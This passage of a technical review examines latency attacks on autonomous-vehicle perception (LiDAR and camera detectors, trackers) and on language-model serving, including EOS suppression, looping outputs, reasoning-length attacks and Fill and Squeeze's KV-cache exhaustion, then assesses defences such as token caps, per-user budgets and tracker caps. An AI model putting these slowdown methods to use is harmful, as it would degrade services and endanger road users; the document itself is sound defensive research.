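before it can begin to respond to something new. Braking takes another 14 metres if the car slows by 7 metres per second every second, a plausible value for hard braking on a dry road. With a normal delay of 0.1 seconds, the car stops after about 15 metres in total, and with a delay of three seconds it needs about 56. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the first car stops in time and the second reaches the pedestrian at full speed. The pedestrian may also appear just after the sensor has recorded the sweep that the detector is working on. If the system drops sweeps, the first result that includes the pedestrian then comes six seconds later, after 83 metres.

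The same calculation gives the extra distance at 50 km/h for the measured slowdowns. The PointPillars figure under SlowLiDAR assumes a normal running time of 34 milliseconds.

| Slowdown | Extra delay | Extra distance before braking |
|---|---|---|
| ADPerf, largest average increase | 0.0115 s | 0.16 m |
| SlowLiDAR, PointPillars | 0.11 s | 1.5 m |
| CP-FREEZER, V2VAM on the RTX 4090 | 0.46 s | 6.3 m |
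| CP-FREEZER, CoAlign on the vehicle's computer | 4.03 s | 56 m |

An automatic fallback can limit this distance. If the car brakes whenever the detector has produced no new result for 0.3 seconds, it travels about 4 metres before braking and stops after about 18 metres in total, however long the detector takes. But the attacker can still force needless emergency stops, which Cao and colleagues note may injure passengers or cause rear-end collisions.

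Other sensors may also detect a hazard in time. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how latency attacks by LiDAR spoofing could lead to a collision. In its analysis, this requires an intense attack and a vehicle that relies mainly on LiDAR when it combines its sensors, and the result still depends on the traffic scenario.

### Crashes in driving simulators

To find out how delay affects driving, researchers use closed-loop simulations, in which the car's decisions change what its sensors record next. The studies below test attacks on camera perception. Neither SlowLiDAR nor CP-FREEZER has been tested this way, since both papers measured computation rather than driving.

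Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, built their own perception, prediction and control software and connected it to CARLA. Their detector, Pix2seq, lists the objects in an image as a series of tokens and stops at an EOS token, so an attacker can delay it the same way they would delay a multimodal language model. The attack raised the detector's average inference time from about 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. At that speed, it could process about 12 images in a 40-second drive instead of 400.

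All 40 simulated runs in which the attacked car followed another vehicle ended in a collision, while none of the runs without the attack did. In another scenario, the attacked car drove through a red light, but the paper does not report how often this happened. The software estimated where other vehicles had moved since the last image, but such predictions usually cover only about two seconds, which is shorter than the delay.

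Delay alone may not explain these crashes, because the attack also falsified some detections. In the case the paper describes in detail, the vehicle ahead was stationary. Driving software that stored that vehicle's position and tracked the car's own movement might have stopped the car even with old images.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the tracker that processes a camera detector's output. Detectors usually limit how many boxes they pass on from each image, but this does not limit how many objects the tracker remembers from earlier images. The tracker keeps an object for some time after it disappears from view, in case another vehicle has only hidden it briefly. With 300 boxes per image and a memory of 30 images, up to 9,000 objects could accumulate. SlowTrack creates false objects in one region of the image after another, so that the tracker treats them as new, and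 makes each group reappear just before the tracker would delete it. Capping the number of tracked objects would limit the tracker's work.

On one common combination of detector and tracker, SlowTrack raised the processing time to 1.08 seconds, about 50 times normal. Ma and colleagues then added modelled delays to Apollo in a driving simulator. The detailed results show crashes in an average of 95% of runs, although the paper's introduction gives 70%. Two earlier attacks on detectors caused crashes in about 30% of runs, and unattacked cars never crashed.

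The crash rates do not follow the measured delays closely. Overload, an earlier attack, delayed the BoT-SORT tracker by 3.2 seconds and caused crashes in half the runs. SlowTrack delayed ByteTrack by 0.62 seconds but caused crashes in 80% of runs in one scenario and 90% in the other. Ma and colleagues say they based the simulated delays on a third tracker, SORT, so the delays in the simulation may have differed from these measurements. It is unclear from the paper how the delays differed between trackers.

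SlowTrack changes the whole image, which an attacker cannot do on a real street. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces in two parking-lot scenes. They filmed the scenes from the viewpoint of a passing car and ran the perception software on the recordings. Processing took 2.5 seconds on average, ranging from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds depending on the tracker, scene and computer. Tracking accounted for 99% of this time. When they adapted SlowTrack for the projector, processing took only 0.28 seconds on average.

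The team next gave simulated cars the delay measured on OC-SORT, the fastest of the three trackers under this attack. The table compares the three studies' driving results, all of which come from simulators.

| Attack | Delay | Simulated situation | Crashes or violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Pix2seq | 3.2 s | Following a car | 40 of 40 runs |
| SlowTrack, digital | Modelled on SORT, 1.1 s | Lane change and junction | 76 of 80 runs |
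| SlowPerception | About 0.9 s | Lane change | 28 of 30 runs |
| SlowPerception | About 0.9 s | Stop sign | 30 of 30 runs |
| SlowTrack, by projector | 0.2–0.3 s | Lane change | 0 of 30 runs |
| SlowTrack, by projector | 0.2–0.3 s | Stop sign | 2 of 30 runs |

SlowPerception's widely quoted 97% rate combines collisions after a lane change with failures to stop at a stop sign, at speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour. Comparison with SlowTrack suggests that harm rises sharply somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds of delay in these situations. The exact point would depend on speed and on the distance to the other car or the sign. SlowTrack's crash rate also fell from 95% to almost zero with physical delivery, which shows how much effect a digital attack can lose even before anyone tests it on a moving car.

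A simulation that only delays the car's perception also leaves out the false objects that cause the delay. Ma and colleagues point out that large numbers of visible false objects may make a car stop before it crashes, and they designed their SlowPerception attack to keep most of them out of the tracker's output. The attacks on LiDAR detectors produce hundreds of false boxes designed to survive NMS, and the car might brake for them as soon as the late result arrives.

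## Whether the reported slowdowns carry over to deployed systems

The reported slowdowns depend on the models, software and normal inputs used in the experiments. A company that runs a chatbot or a car sets its own output cap, shares each GPU between many requests, and may use much faster code. Most of these choices shrink the reported amplification factors, but some can enlarge them.

### The highest factor an output cap allows

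An attacked answer cannot be longer than the output cap. If normal answers average n tokens and the cap is C tokens, then

amplification factor ≤ C / n

BLIP's normal output is 10 tokens long and InstructBLIP's is 64, so the 512-token cap used for verbose images limits the increase in length to 51 times for BLIP and 8 times for InstructBLIP. No attack under this cap could have given InstructBLIP the 32-fold increase that BLIP reached. The table applies the same arithmetic to results from earlier sections.

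| Model and attack | Normal answer (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Highest possible factor | Factor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, verbose images | 10 | 512 | 51× | 32× |
| MiniGPT-4, verbose images | 45 | 512 | 11× | 7.1× |
| InstructBLIP, verbose images | 64 | 512 | 8.0× | 2.2× |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, verbose-text induction | 158 | 1,024 | 6.5× | 6.5× |
| InternVL3-8B, ChronoPatch | 243 | 1,024 | 4.2× | 4.2× |
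| Qwen3-VL-8B, ChronoPatch | 395 | 1,024 | 2.6× | 2.3× |

The three newest models have smaller factors than BLIP even though the attacks on them filled at least 90% of the cap, compared with 62% on BLIP.

A token cap limits increases in time and energy more than increases in output length, because some of the time and energy used doesn't depend on length. BLIP-2's normal captions average 8.8 tokens, so a 512-token cap lets them grow by a factor of at most 58. By the linear formula derived earlier for that model, energy can then increase by a factor of only about 45.

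Commercial services often have much higher caps. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give the output limit of Gemini 3.0 Pro as about 65,000 tokens, which is about 160 times the length of a 400-token answer. An attack could therefore cause a large slowdown even when normal answers are long, if it can keep the model writing for long enough. But Verbose images filled only 31% of a 2,048-token cap on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and ChronoPatch made answers only 1.4 to 1.8 times longer in tests on three commercial models.

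Models that reason before they answer also have longer normal outputs, so lengthening the answer increases the total by a smaller factor. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer, an attack that adds 400 tokens to the answer makes the answer five times longer but raises the total only from 1,100 to 1,500 tokens, a factor of about 1.4. An attacker gains more by lengthening the reasoning. ReasoningBomb, a text-prompt attack of this kind from Gu and colleagues, produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times the normal number. Its headline figure of 286.7 is the ratio of output length to the length of the attacker's prompt, not a measure of slowdown.

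An attack that increases output by a small factor can still add a lot of computation. ReasoningBomb's results imply that normal queries took roughly 3,000 tokens, so the attack added almost 16,000. Even the largest possible factor for BLIP, 51, would add only about 500 tokens. Long reasoning can also strain a service without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute disruptions after the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to heavy traffic combined with an underestimate of how much computation its reasoning would need.

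### How a server shares a GPU between requests

Timing one answer shows how long the sender waits. An operator also needs to know how long other users wait, which depends on how the server shares its GPUs among requests.

At each decoding step, a GPU can produce the next token for many requests at once. With static batching, the server starts a group of requests and waits for the longest answer to finish before it starts the next group, so one very long answer delays everyone. With continuous batching, as soon as one request finishes, the server gives its slot to a waiting request. A long answer then occupies one slot while the server processes shorter answers in the others.

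Requests also share memory. For every token in the prompt and the answer, each layer of the model stores vectors called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. This store is the KV cache. It grows with every new token, and a request normally keeps its part until it finishes. Consider a model with 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token. If each of these vectors has 128 numbers of two bytes, one token takes up

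2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

If 27 GB of GPU memory is left after the model loads, the cache can hold about 180,000 tokens across all users, enough for about 180 requests of 1,000 tokens each at once.

Wang and Fan's team used vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, to measure the effect of long answers on other users. They ran Qwen3-8B on a 48 GB graphics card with a batch size of 16. When half to three quarters of the requests were LoopLLM attacks, which make a model repeat itself, normal users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token. The time between tokens rose by about 7%, because the GPU reads the cached keys and values of all running requests at every step.

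Wang and colleagues also derive that one attack request delays a normal user's first token by at most T/B on average, where T is the time the server takes to process the attacker's prompt and B is the server's number of slots. This limit holds however long the attacked answer becomes. With 16 slots and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the limit is about 6 milliseconds.

This limit assumes that the server has free slots and free memory, which long answers can use up. Suppose half the requests are attacks, and each occupies a slot for 2,000 steps while a normal request needs 100. The attacks would then take up 95% of the slot time. A server with only enough capacity for normal traffic would soon run out of slots, so normal requests would have to queue. The first test probably put little pressure on memory either, since 16 requests would fill a cache like the one in the example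 only if they averaged about 11,000 tokens each.

### Fill and Squeeze

Wang and colleagues propose an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which targets the shared memory. In the first stage, requests with long answers fill the KV cache. By default, vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival, so if the first one doesn't fit into memory, all those behind it have to wait too, even if they are small enough to fit. In the second stage, a little more demand makes the server evict a running request to free memory. The server must later recompute that request's cache or copy it back, which can take far more work than the attacker's small addition. Without inside access, the attacker estimates how full the memory is from how fast tokens arrive.

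The team compared it with LoopLLM, Engorgio, which suppresses the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and ExtendAttack, which encodes parts of a question so that the model has to decode them at length. The table gives the average time in seconds that normal users waited for their first token on a single GPU.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
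| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ordinary prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Attacking the scheduler and cache directly did much more harm than longer answers alone on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The difference was small on the DeepSeek model, where ExtendAttack by itself caused a longer wait than Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues call the earlier attacks largely ineffective, which fits Engorgio but not ExtendAttack or LoopLLM. ExtendAttack multiplied the wait by about 80 on Gemma3-12B and 166 on the DeepSeek model. LoopLLM forced the server to evict requests more than 3,400 times on Gemma3-12B. Long answers can therefore exhaust the memory without deliberate timing if enough of them run at once.

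The abstract reports that Fill and Squeeze causes slowdowns of 75 to 742 times compared with no attack. The paper also claims an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks. Compared with the strongest earlier attack on each model, the better version of Fill and Squeeze made the wait 20, 10 and 1.2 times as long.

The advantage of Fill and Squeeze was also small in a separate test on reasoning tasks. On Qwen3-8B, ExtendAttack alone made users wait 20.1 seconds, and adding Fill and Squeeze raised this to 27.7 seconds. On the DeepSeek model, the wait rose from 11.0 to 13.2 seconds. When models reason at length, long outputs alone may therefore cause most of the delay, and targeting the scheduler may add comparatively little.

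All these experiments used text. An image attack that produces long answers should use memory in the same way, and the image also takes up some of the cache from the start. In the example above, about 180 attacked answers of 1,000 tokens each would have to run at the same time to fill the cache.

### What single-GPU tests leave out

Large services spread their work over many GPUs, which gives them more memory for the cache. When Wang and colleagues kept the strength of the attack fixed and divided the model between four GPUs instead of two, normal users waited much less. With eight GPUs, the attack no longer worked. This shows that attackers need a stronger attack when a service has more capacity, but such an attack might still have succeeded against eight GPUs.

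Other users' requests can make an attack cheaper. In a test with recorded traffic patterns, Fill and Squeeze cost about 40% less at busy times because normal requests had already filled part of the cache. A test on an otherwise idle GPU would not show this effect.

On a busy server, a modest increase in work can cause long delays. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and one server, the average time from arrival to completion is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the server is busy. If the number of requests doubles and u rises from 45% to 90%, that time becomes 5.5 times as long. Gu and colleagues report a similar effect from GateDrain, an attack on systems that send a request to a large cloud model when a small local model is unsure. The attack raised demand on the cloud model by a factor of 2.16. In a simulated service near its capacity, the 99th-percentile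 delay for normal requests became about ten times as long.

With batching, the GPU reads the model's weights once per step for all running requests, so an extra token in a large batch should take much less energy than the 1.4 joules estimated earlier for BLIP-2. The Fill and Squeeze experiments measured delay and the attacker's cost in dollars, but not energy.

Wang and colleagues used vLLM's default settings, with no per-customer memory limits or input filters, and did not test any public service. They say that several common safeguards would weaken the attack, so a commercial service may behave differently.

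### EVADE and the attacks on camera detectors

Attacks on NMS have faced a more direct practical test. In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues present EVADE, a framework for judging whether an attack would work in realistic conditions. They applied it to four attacks on camera-based detectors:

- Daedalus, originally meant to cause false detections, shrinks the boxes so that NMS cannot discard them.
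- Overload maximises the number of candidate boxes.
- Phantom Sponges uses a universal perturbation to add false boxes while keeping the real detections.
- Beyond PhantomSponges is a later version that also makes the boxes overlap less.

Gu and colleagues report an evaluation covering 15 YOLO detectors, seven hardware platforms, three datasets, three defences and three export formats, which prepare a model for different software. They also tested models with their numbers reduced to 8-bit integers. The team generated 114 sets of attacked images.

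The attacks did not transfer between versions of YOLO, or between larger and smaller models of the same version. An attacker would therefore have to know exactly which model the victim uses. The universal perturbations of Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on new datasets, even when both datasets showed road scenes. Changing the export format did not stop the attacks, and Overload also worked on the 8-bit models.

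To estimate the delay, the team timed NMS on each platform with different numbers of artificial boxes. They compared the results with budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds for the tasks that use the detections. They concluded that NMS on a GPU would stay within these budgets because the detectors cannot propose enough boxes to exceed them. YOLOv5 proposes at most about 25,000 boxes, and YOLOv8 about 8,000. On a CPU, NMS could take 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but less than half a second with YOLOv8. This difference is plausible because 25,000 boxes form about 312 million pairs, while 8,000 form only 32 million. In the abstract, they call these attacks "just fantasy" in their current form.

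Gu and colleagues object to the study's measure of the attacks' effect, the number of boxes that leave NMS. The YOLO software compares all the admitted candidates before it cuts the result to a maximum, 300 by default, so the count cannot exceed that maximum however much work NMS has done. One of the three defences lowered the maximum from 300 to 10. This reduced the count under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, but it does not show that NMS ran any faster.

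They also point out that they reached the conclusion about hardware by combining timing curves with budgets, without timing each attack on each platform. Artificial boxes may overlap differently from those an attack creates, and overlap affects the running time of some NMS software. Timing NMS alone also leaves out delays in later stages and competition from other programs on the same processor.

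Other measurements showed larger effects, though most are still well under a second. *Overload* (2023), the original paper on that attack, reports that YOLOv5s took 13 times as long as normal on a Jetson NX. The normal median was 16.4 milliseconds, so the attacked time was roughly 210 milliseconds. Over 90% of the attacked images produced more than 20,000 false objects, close to the model's maximum of 25,200. According to the paper, the strength of the attack depends on the hardware.

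*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) tested Overload on detectors converted to ONNX and TensorRT, two formats for faster execution, and running time still rose by factors of 1.1 to 13.5. However, the conversion covered only the neural network and left out TensorRT's own NMS component, so these factors do not show how well that component resists the attack. In a separate check, the NMS component's running time also increased with the number of boxes.

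Whether such delays matter depends on the system's time budget. A delay of 210 milliseconds fits within a budget of 500 milliseconds but not one of 100, and a camera that records 30 images per second takes six more in that time. Gu and colleagues also describe Groundswell, an attack that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. The longer time is well within EVADE's budgets but too slow to process every image from such a camera. EVADE gives good reason to doubt that attacks on GPU-run NMS cause delays of several seconds, but it does not rule out missed deadlines in systems with tighter budgets.

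### What this implies for LiDAR

EVADE's finding on transfer probably applies to LiDAR detectors, although the paper did not test them. SlowLiDAR also lost most of its effect on detectors other than the one used to craft the point cloud.

The timing finding is harder to apply to LiDAR because LiDAR research code often uses much slower NMS. In the CP-FREEZER experiments, CoAlign's delay was at least 3.4 microseconds per pair of boxes. In the Groundswell test, 19,000 boxes formed about 180 million pairs and added 26 milliseconds, or about 0.15 nanoseconds per pair. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because LiDAR boxes can point in any direction and the overlap between rotated boxes takes more arithmetic to compute. But the per-pair delays differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so most of the gap probably comes from the software.

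If a GPU compared rotated boxes a hundred times more slowly than in the Groundswell test, 1,000 boxes would still take only about 7 milliseconds. A deployed LiDAR detector with fast NMS and a limit of 1,000 boxes should therefore be much less vulnerable than CP-FREEZER's multi-second delays suggest. ADPerf supports this, as it slowed detectors from Apollo and Autoware by at most 11.5 milliseconds on average. Hardware and software differences strongly affected SlowLiDAR's results, but it still made PointPillars take four times as long with NMS written in C++. Nobody has tested a strong white-box attack on a LiDAR detector with fully optimised software, so the true delay remains uncertain.

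Faster NMS would not protect the other stages. *TrackFlood* (Gu et al., 2026) attacks camera systems whose detectors do not use NMS. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but false detections slowed the tracker that follows them. With one common tracker, a faint perturbation made the whole system take 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, but it still met every 33-millisecond deadline. In a stress test with another tracker and a perturbation four times as strong, the system took up to 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. LiDAR systems without NMS may be vulnerable in the same way, but this too needs testing.

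### What a sound measurement reports

Gu and colleagues add that researchers must not use the length or delay measured under attack to choose the matched normal inputs for the baseline, since the attack would then influence its own baseline. Running one attacked image a hundred times shows only how much its timing fluctuates between runs. Measuring how the effect varies between images requires many pairs of normal and attacked inputs.

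A paper on language models should state the output cap, the decoding method, the batch size and how many answers reached the cap under attack. A paper on detectors should state the image or grid resolution, the confidence threshold, the NMS software and the processor that runs it. It should also report how many boxes enter NMS and the limit on that number. Both should name the hardware and give times in seconds as well as slowdown factors.

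Readers also need to know what share of the normal running time the attacked stage takes. SlowTrack slowed the tracking stage by an average factor of 454 but the whole system by only 28. If a stage normally takes a share f of the total time T, and the deadline is D, the system misses the deadline only if the stage slows by a factor greater than

1 + (D/T − 1) / f

PointPillars, for example, normally takes 34 milliseconds, about 36% of it in NMS. NMS would have to slow by a factor of more than 6.4 for the detector to miss a 100-millisecond deadline, and by more than 14.6 for it to miss a 200-millisecond deadline. SlowLiDAR slowed NMS by a factor of about 9.7, so under the same attack PointPillars would miss the 100-millisecond deadline but meet the 200-millisecond one.

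Averages can hide the worst delays. During the LoopLLM attack on Qwen3-8B, normal users waited 1.8 seconds on average for the first token, but the 99th percentile was 58 seconds, meaning that about 1% of requests took at least that long. The 99th percentile can also miss long delays. On the DeepSeek model, the average was 1.07 seconds and the 99th percentile only 0.56, so the slowest 1% of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average. Researchers should therefore report several percentiles and the longest delay. Even the longest observed delay may not be the worst case, because a better attack might find a slower input.

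For real-time systems, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in missed deadlines in percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold but adds only 0.9 points, and if the system normally misses none, the ratio is undefined. The number of consecutive misses also matters, because a car can usually cope with one late result more easily than with ten in a row. The time the system takes to recover after the attack ends matters too.

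Researchers need to measure energy separately over the whole run and state the power meter's coverage and sampling rate. Multiplying a single power reading by the running time, as in several of the image experiments, is not enough. On a shared server, researchers could divide the total energy by the number of normal requests completed, with and without the attack. That would include the energy used on evicted requests, which is left out when they measure only the attacker's own answer.

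## Limits on output length and on intermediate work

An operator can cap the work that each input causes without deciding whether the input is hostile. A filter that tries to recognise attacks will miss some of them, and an attacker can search for inputs that get past it. A cap applies to every input, so the attacker has no classifier to fool, but it also restricts ordinary inputs that need more work than it allows. In their survey, Gu and colleagues favour caps because they don't rely on recognising attacks, but stress that a cap protects only the stage whose work it limits.

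### Before or after the expensive stage

An admission cap limits how many items enter a computationally intensive stage, and an emission cap limits how many results leave it. The maximum of 300 detections in Ultralytics' widely used YOLO software is an emission cap, because the software applies it only after non-maximum suppression (NMS). Lowering that maximum does not reduce the computation in NMS, but capping the number of candidates that enter NMS does.

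Suppose 1,000 candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold and none overlap. The table gives the number of comparisons NMS needs under different limits.

| Limit | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| None | 499,500 |
| Keep 300 detections after NMS has finished | 499,500 |
| Stop NMS once it has kept 300 detections | 254,150 |
| Admit only the 300 highest-scoring candidates | 44,850 |

According to Gu and colleagues, Ultralytics' software does not stop NMS early, so its cap on emitted detections helps only the stages after NMS. For example, a tracker that receives at most 10 detections per image has fewer to match.

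The admission cap saves the most work, but it can lose real objects even in a scene with fairly few of them, because it applies before NMS removes duplicates. If ten cars have 100 candidate boxes each, the 300 highest-scoring boxes may all belong to the three nearest cars, and the detector would then miss the other seven.

### Token caps

In a language model, a cap on output length also limits decoding work, because each token the model generates takes one decoding step. A cap of 512 tokens allows at most 512 steps, whatever the image contains. The cap also limits how much of the shared KV cache an answer can occupy. At the 147,456 bytes per token calculated earlier, an answer of 1,024 tokens takes up at most 151 MB. The cap does not limit the work of encoding the image and processing the prompt, which happens before the model generates any output.

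Token caps work best when the operator knows how long a proper answer should be. The *VidDoS* patch made Video-LLaVA write 411 tokens in reply to driving questions that it normally answered in two tokens, which added about 11 seconds. A cap of 10 tokens would have limited the added delay to about 0.2 seconds and still left room for the normal answers.

Many operators set output limits far above the length of a typical answer. Gu and colleagues cite a study that found limits of 500 to 600 tokens on 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models, although typical translations are much shorter. A model that describes pictures or reasons through problems needs a higher limit, because the operator cannot know how long the next legitimate answer will be. A low limit would cut off some correct answers, especially to the hardest questions.

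Truncation can also remove the useful part of an attacked answer. The reflection backdoor puts an irrelevant passage before the answer about the road, so a low cap could keep the passage and cut off the answer. Hidden Tail puts its extra tokens after the real answer, so a cap removes them without losing the answer.

Some systems adjust the limit to the request. Token-budget-aware routing estimates how many tokens each request will need and sends it to a suitably sized group of servers. *Conformal Thinking* stops a model's reasoning when a statistical test suggests the model is confident enough or more reasoning is unlikely to help. Its guarantee holds only under the test's assumptions, which a crafted input may violate. Gu and colleagues report no tests of either method against an attacker who adapts to it.

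### Encouraging short answers

A prompt or extra training can make a model write less without setting a limit. The survey reports that Concise CoT, which tells the model to reason concisely, shortened responses by about 48%. CoT-Valve adjusts the model's weights instead. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average reasoning length from 741 to 225 tokens and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%.

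These methods reduce the time and energy a model normally uses, but neither sets a maximum. A model may not follow an instruction to be brief, and an attacker who writes the prompt can leave the instruction out. A crafted image may also weaken the methods' effect, since attacks such as verbose images suppress the EOS token where the model would normally stop. An operator who wants a guaranteed limit has to count tokens in the serving software and stop the model at the cap.

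### Budgets for each user and early termination

A token cap limits the length of each answer but not how many answers a user can request. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes unbounded consumption in its 2025 list of ten major risks for language model applications. It recommends rate limits, per-user quotas and timeouts.

*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines a budget for each user with early termination of long answers. For every request, the system records the running time, peak GPU use, peak memory, input length and output length. It then compares the amount and pattern of resource use with those of normal requests. The user's reputation score drops sharply if both fall outside the normal range and rises if both are normal. The server answers the users with the highest scores first and gradually restores the scores of those who have waited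 a long time.

The reputation score also sets a soft limit on the length of the user's answers:

L = L_min + (S / S₀)(L_max − L_min)

Here S is the user's current score, S₀ is the score every new user starts with, L_max is the maximum for the whole system, and L_min is twice the average length of a normal answer. Once an answer passes L tokens, the system adjusts the score of the EOS token to make the model more likely to stop. The adjustment grows if the answer keeps repeating a token.

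PD³F directly counters attacks that suppress EOS, but it does not guarantee that the answer ends at L tokens. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists it among the hard limits, although only L_max is a strict cap. The published formula may also be flawed. It multiplies the EOS score by a factor that grows with the extra length, so a negative score could become more negative and make EOS less likely. Repetition would eventually correct this by raising the score above zero, but an attacked answer that does not repeat itself might not stop.

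Zhang and colleagues tested six text models, with up to 72 billion parameters, against three attacks that use text prompts or poisoned training. In most tests, normal users got more than four times as many requests completed per second as under first-come, first-served scheduling, and more than twice as many as under round-robin scheduling, in which users take turns. Total throughput, including attack requests, was 1.2 to 2.6 times that of first-come, first-served scheduling, depending on the model. Scheduling and early termination both contributed. In a test with a higher share of attacks, early termination roughly halved the total processing time.

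The paper says PD³F preserves normal performance when there is no attack. That fits the results for five of the models, whose throughput changed by between −5% and +24% relative to first-come, first-served scheduling. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, however, throughput fell from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per second, so the same set of requests took two-thirds longer.

PD³F's experiments did not include images. The soft limit should work the same way whether an image or a prompt prolongs the answer, but many image attacks would not reach it. In the *ChronoPatch* experiments, for example, verbose images raised the average length of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers from about 395 to 727 tokens, which is still below the lowest soft limit of twice the normal length, or 790 tokens. ChronoPatch itself raised InternVL3-8B's answers from 243 to 1,022 tokens, well above that model's lowest limit of 486.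 PD³F could shorten those answers once the user's score had fallen.

The score can fall only after the system has measured a resource-intensive request. A new user starts at S₀, for which the formula gives the system-wide maximum, so an attacker could avoid the lower limits by repeatedly opening accounts. If an innocent user's software picks up a crafted image from the internet, that user's score falls rather than the attacker's.

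### Limiting the work of NMS

In the SlowLiDAR experiments, an admission cap of 3,000 boxes weakened the attack on PIXOR, but NMS time still rose by 47 times its normal value. This experiment provides a LiDAR measurement of NMS time under an admission cap, although the survey describes measurements under different caps as missing from the literature.

Reducing the cap from 3,000 to 300 would cut the worst-case number of comparisons about a hundredfold, because that number grows roughly with the square of the cap. Liu and colleagues object that tighter caps harm normal detection, but they give no accuracy figures for particular caps. An operator would have to measure how many real objects the detector misses at each cap, especially in crowded streets.

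Another approach is constant-time NMS, which does the same amount of work for every input. Researchers proposed it mainly to stop attackers from learning about a system's internal data by timing its responses, but it would also prevent crafted inputs from slowing NMS. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrackShield* that the code released with that proposal implements the timing attack but not the defence.

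A constant-time version must do the maximum work even on an empty road, so it needs fast software and a low admission cap. With a cap of 1,000 boxes, it would make 499,500 comparisons on every sweep. These would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the speed implied by the Groundswell test on a desktop graphics card, but 1.7 seconds at the speed implied by the CP-FREEZER results for CoAlign, which would make the detector as slow on every sweep as it was under attack. The running time would still vary a little because of memory access and other programs on the same processor.

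A time guard limits the delay directly by stopping a task that runs too long. Ultralytics' software, for example, abandons the remaining images in a batch when post-processing exceeds a time limit. Later stages then receive partial results or none. In a car, a time guard is useful only if the driving software has a safe response to a missing result, such as slowing down or relying on another sensor.

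### Moving the load to the tracker

Some newer detectors avoid the problem by not using NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn during training to give each object a single box. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, always produces 300 predictions, each with a confidence score. False objects do not slow these detectors, but they can still slow the tracker that follows.

*TrackFlood* raises the confidence of many predictions at once and favours those far apart, because the tracker would probably treat them as separate objects. On driving scenes from KITTI, a faint universal perturbation increased RT-DETR's detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per image. The tracker's running time rose from 3.06 to 6.80 milliseconds, a factor of 2.2. The whole system took only 1.22 times as long, because most of its time went to the detector, whose running time was unaffected.

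The same paper tests an admission cap, placed between the detector and the tracker, that passes on only the highest-confidence detections. The table gives results for a faint perturbation with ByteTrack as the tracker. The slowdown is measured for the whole system, and the share kept is the share of detections admitted on normal images.

| Detector | Cap per image | Normal detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
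|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

At this attack strength, the strictest caps do more harm than good. On RT-DETR, the operator would discard more than half of the normal detections to prevent an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. A cap might be worth this loss under the much stronger perturbation that made the system miss its deadlines, but the paper does not test that case. It also does not check how many of the discarded detections were real objects.

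A cap that ranks detections by confidence also lets an attacker hide real objects. If the false detections score higher than a pedestrian, they can fill every place under the cap, and the tracker finishes on time but never receives the pedestrian. The paper also tests a separate limit for each region of the image, so that false detections in one region cannot take every place. With a limit of three per region, RT-DETR kept only a third of its normal detections.

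### Caps inside the tracker

SlowTrack works by making false objects build up in the tracker's memory, which a limit on detections per image does not prevent. TrackShield therefore places its caps inside ByteTrack, at the step that compares remembered objects with new detections.

ByteTrack makes these comparisons in three stages. It matches its tracks, or remembered objects, with the most confident detections, then tries to match leftover tracks with weaker detections, and finally checks recently created tracks that it has not yet confirmed. TrackShield limits both the tracks and the detections that enter each stage. In the main experiment, the three stages admitted at most 24 tracks and 20 detections, 4 and 19, and 2 and 4. The tracker therefore compared no more than

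24 × 20 + 4 × 19 + 2 × 4 = 564

pairs per image. The caps come from the 99th percentile of the counts in normal footage, plus a small margin.

TrackShield also responds when the tracker's workload looks abnormal. If the workload rises suddenly, it limits the number of new tracks, and if the anomaly lasts, it also deletes tracks that look unreliable. These responses can be wrong for a given scene, but the caps on the three stages always apply.

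The team ran SlowTrack's published attack code on a Jetson AGX Orin. They put no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the test shows how TrackShield performs under a heavy load, not against a faint attack. They set the deadline at 50 milliseconds because 33 milliseconds would have been too strict even without an attack. The table gives the average number of remembered tracks, the average tracking time and the share of images that missed the deadline.

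| Condition | Tracks | Tracking time | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
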